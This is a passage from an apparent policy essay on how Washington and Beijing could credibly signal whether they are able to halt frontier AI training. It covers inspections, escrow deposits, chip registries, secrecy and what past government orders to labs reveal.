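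Patell and Guest say inspection has to establish that the models a rival knows about are what the government says they are, and that there are no others. The second is much harder, because it may require tracking large amounts of computing across the country. A government that is pretending could let inspectors into its best-known data center and train models somewhere else. Inspectors who choose sites at short notice, from a list they have checked against chip sales, would be harder to fool.

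Accepting technical help is a weaker signal of real inability than accepting inspection. A government loses nothing by sending officials on a foreign training course, but it gives up a good deal by letting outsiders install power meters that keep running after they leave.

A penalty could be an escrow, which Patell and Guest discuss as a reducible cost. The government would deposit assets with a third party, recover them if it kept its promise and forfeit them if it didn't. A government claiming inability would have to promise something it can deliver. Washington might get its deposit back if it had a working reporting rule and trained inspectors by an agreed date. If the condition were a successful halt, a government that truly couldn't halt its labs would expect to lose its deposit and would refuse to sign, as would one feigning inability.

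The deposit would also have to be large. A few hundred million dollars is only a few days' revenue for Anthropic, so a deposit of that size would hardly deter a government that wanted its labs to keep going. Patell and Guest concede that such mechanisms have little precedent. In the United States, Congress would have to approve the money, which might be as hard as passing a halt law.

Data on computing would include who owns the chips, where they are and which large runs they have been used for. A rival can check part of this, since Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad are easier to leave out of such a list, so a Chinese list would be less convincing than an American one. Even a complete list of chips wouldn't show what each lab was doing with them.

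If Trump asked Congress for the power to halt AI labs, the value of the request as a signal would depend on whether Congress might agree. A president feigning inability would choose a bill that had no chance of passing, or one whose conditions for a halt would almost never be met. Beijing should look for a promise to sign a particular bill and a real White House effort to find the votes. A request may become more informative in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, if that makes a halt law more likely to pass. A request for new powers from Beijing would mean little, because it already has the authority to halt its labs.

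Funding is the easiest signal to fake. The extra money that the Bureau of Industry and Security wants for enforcement is small compared with the labs' revenue. The money's purpose is also ambiguous, which Yoder identifies as a general problem with reassurance. The bureau enforces export controls, many of them against China, so Beijing could reasonably see a bigger budget as hostile. Money for inspecting American data centers would be more convincing.

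### How secrecy blocks honest signals

Nearly all the better signals require a government to reveal what it can and can't do. To prove that it can't detect hidden training runs, Washington would have to show Beijing what its agencies can see. That would also tell every other adversary which activities those agencies don't watch. A list of data centers would help saboteurs as well as inspectors.

A government may hide its abilities even when it wants a deal. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) shows that a strong state may pretend to be weak in a crisis because an enemy that underestimates it is easier to surprise in war. An intelligence agency that could detect secret training runs would have a similar reason to deny that it could, whether or not the president wanted a halt.

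Yoder points out that when honest governments keep quiet, pretenders can hide among them. In the noisy example, suppose secrecy rules cut the share of honest governments that send the signal from 70% to 30%, while pretenders still send it 20% of the time. The rival's belief that the government is honest then rises only from 40% to 50% when it sees the signal, and falls only to 37% when it doesn't.

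Washington has not published its framework for reviewing new models, so Beijing can't tell whether the framework's limits on internal use are weak or strong. Publishing weak limits would support a claim that the US government has little control over what labs do in private, while publishing strong ones would undermine it.

The two governments could reduce the problem by revealing less. A power meter that reports only whether a site appears to be training would not disclose the lab's code or the government's intelligence methods. A neutral country could hold the full list of sites and let inspectors visit a random sample. Both sides could hand over their data at the same time, so neither is exposed first. None of these measures would show a rival how good the other side's spies are, which the rival wouldn't need to know to check a halt.

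### What past orders reveal about training

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, which they can't change, such as a criminal record. A government's past orders and threats are indices. Washington can't undo the June export order or its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Beijing can't undo the Manus order. Each is evidence against a later claim that the government can't stop its labs, although none involved stopping a training run.

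A rival can judge how much an order counts against a claim of inability by asking how likely the order would have been if the claim were true. Washington could have sent the June letter even if it had no legal power over domestic training, because export law doesn't depend on that power. The letter is therefore almost no evidence about whether Washington has legal authority to stop training. It also provides little evidence about detection, because a withdrawn model is much easier to notice than a stopped training run.

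Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, so Washington would struggle to argue that its labs would ignore one. Officials were also willing to act on doubtful legal grounds when they wanted a model withdrawn. If the same administration then told Beijing that the Defense Production Act was too uncertain even to try, it would be applying a much stricter standard than it did in June, which would suggest unwillingness.

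The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is closer to a halt on training, but it was narrow and depended on the companies' consent. The Manus order and the Bitcoin ban show that Beijing can pressure founders and close large computing sites, but they don't show that it could find a training run a lab had hidden.

Past orders become less informative with time. Patell and Guest note that a government's aims can change with its personnel, and its powers can change too. If the Defense Production Act lapses, the Pentagon's threat to use it will be much weaker evidence of what a president can do.

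As far as outsiders know, neither Washington nor Beijing has tried to stop a frontier training run, but that is weak evidence that they can't. If Washington ordered a lab to stop a run for a week, for any reason, and the lab complied, Beijing would learn more about Washington's ability to halt training than from every order about releasing models.
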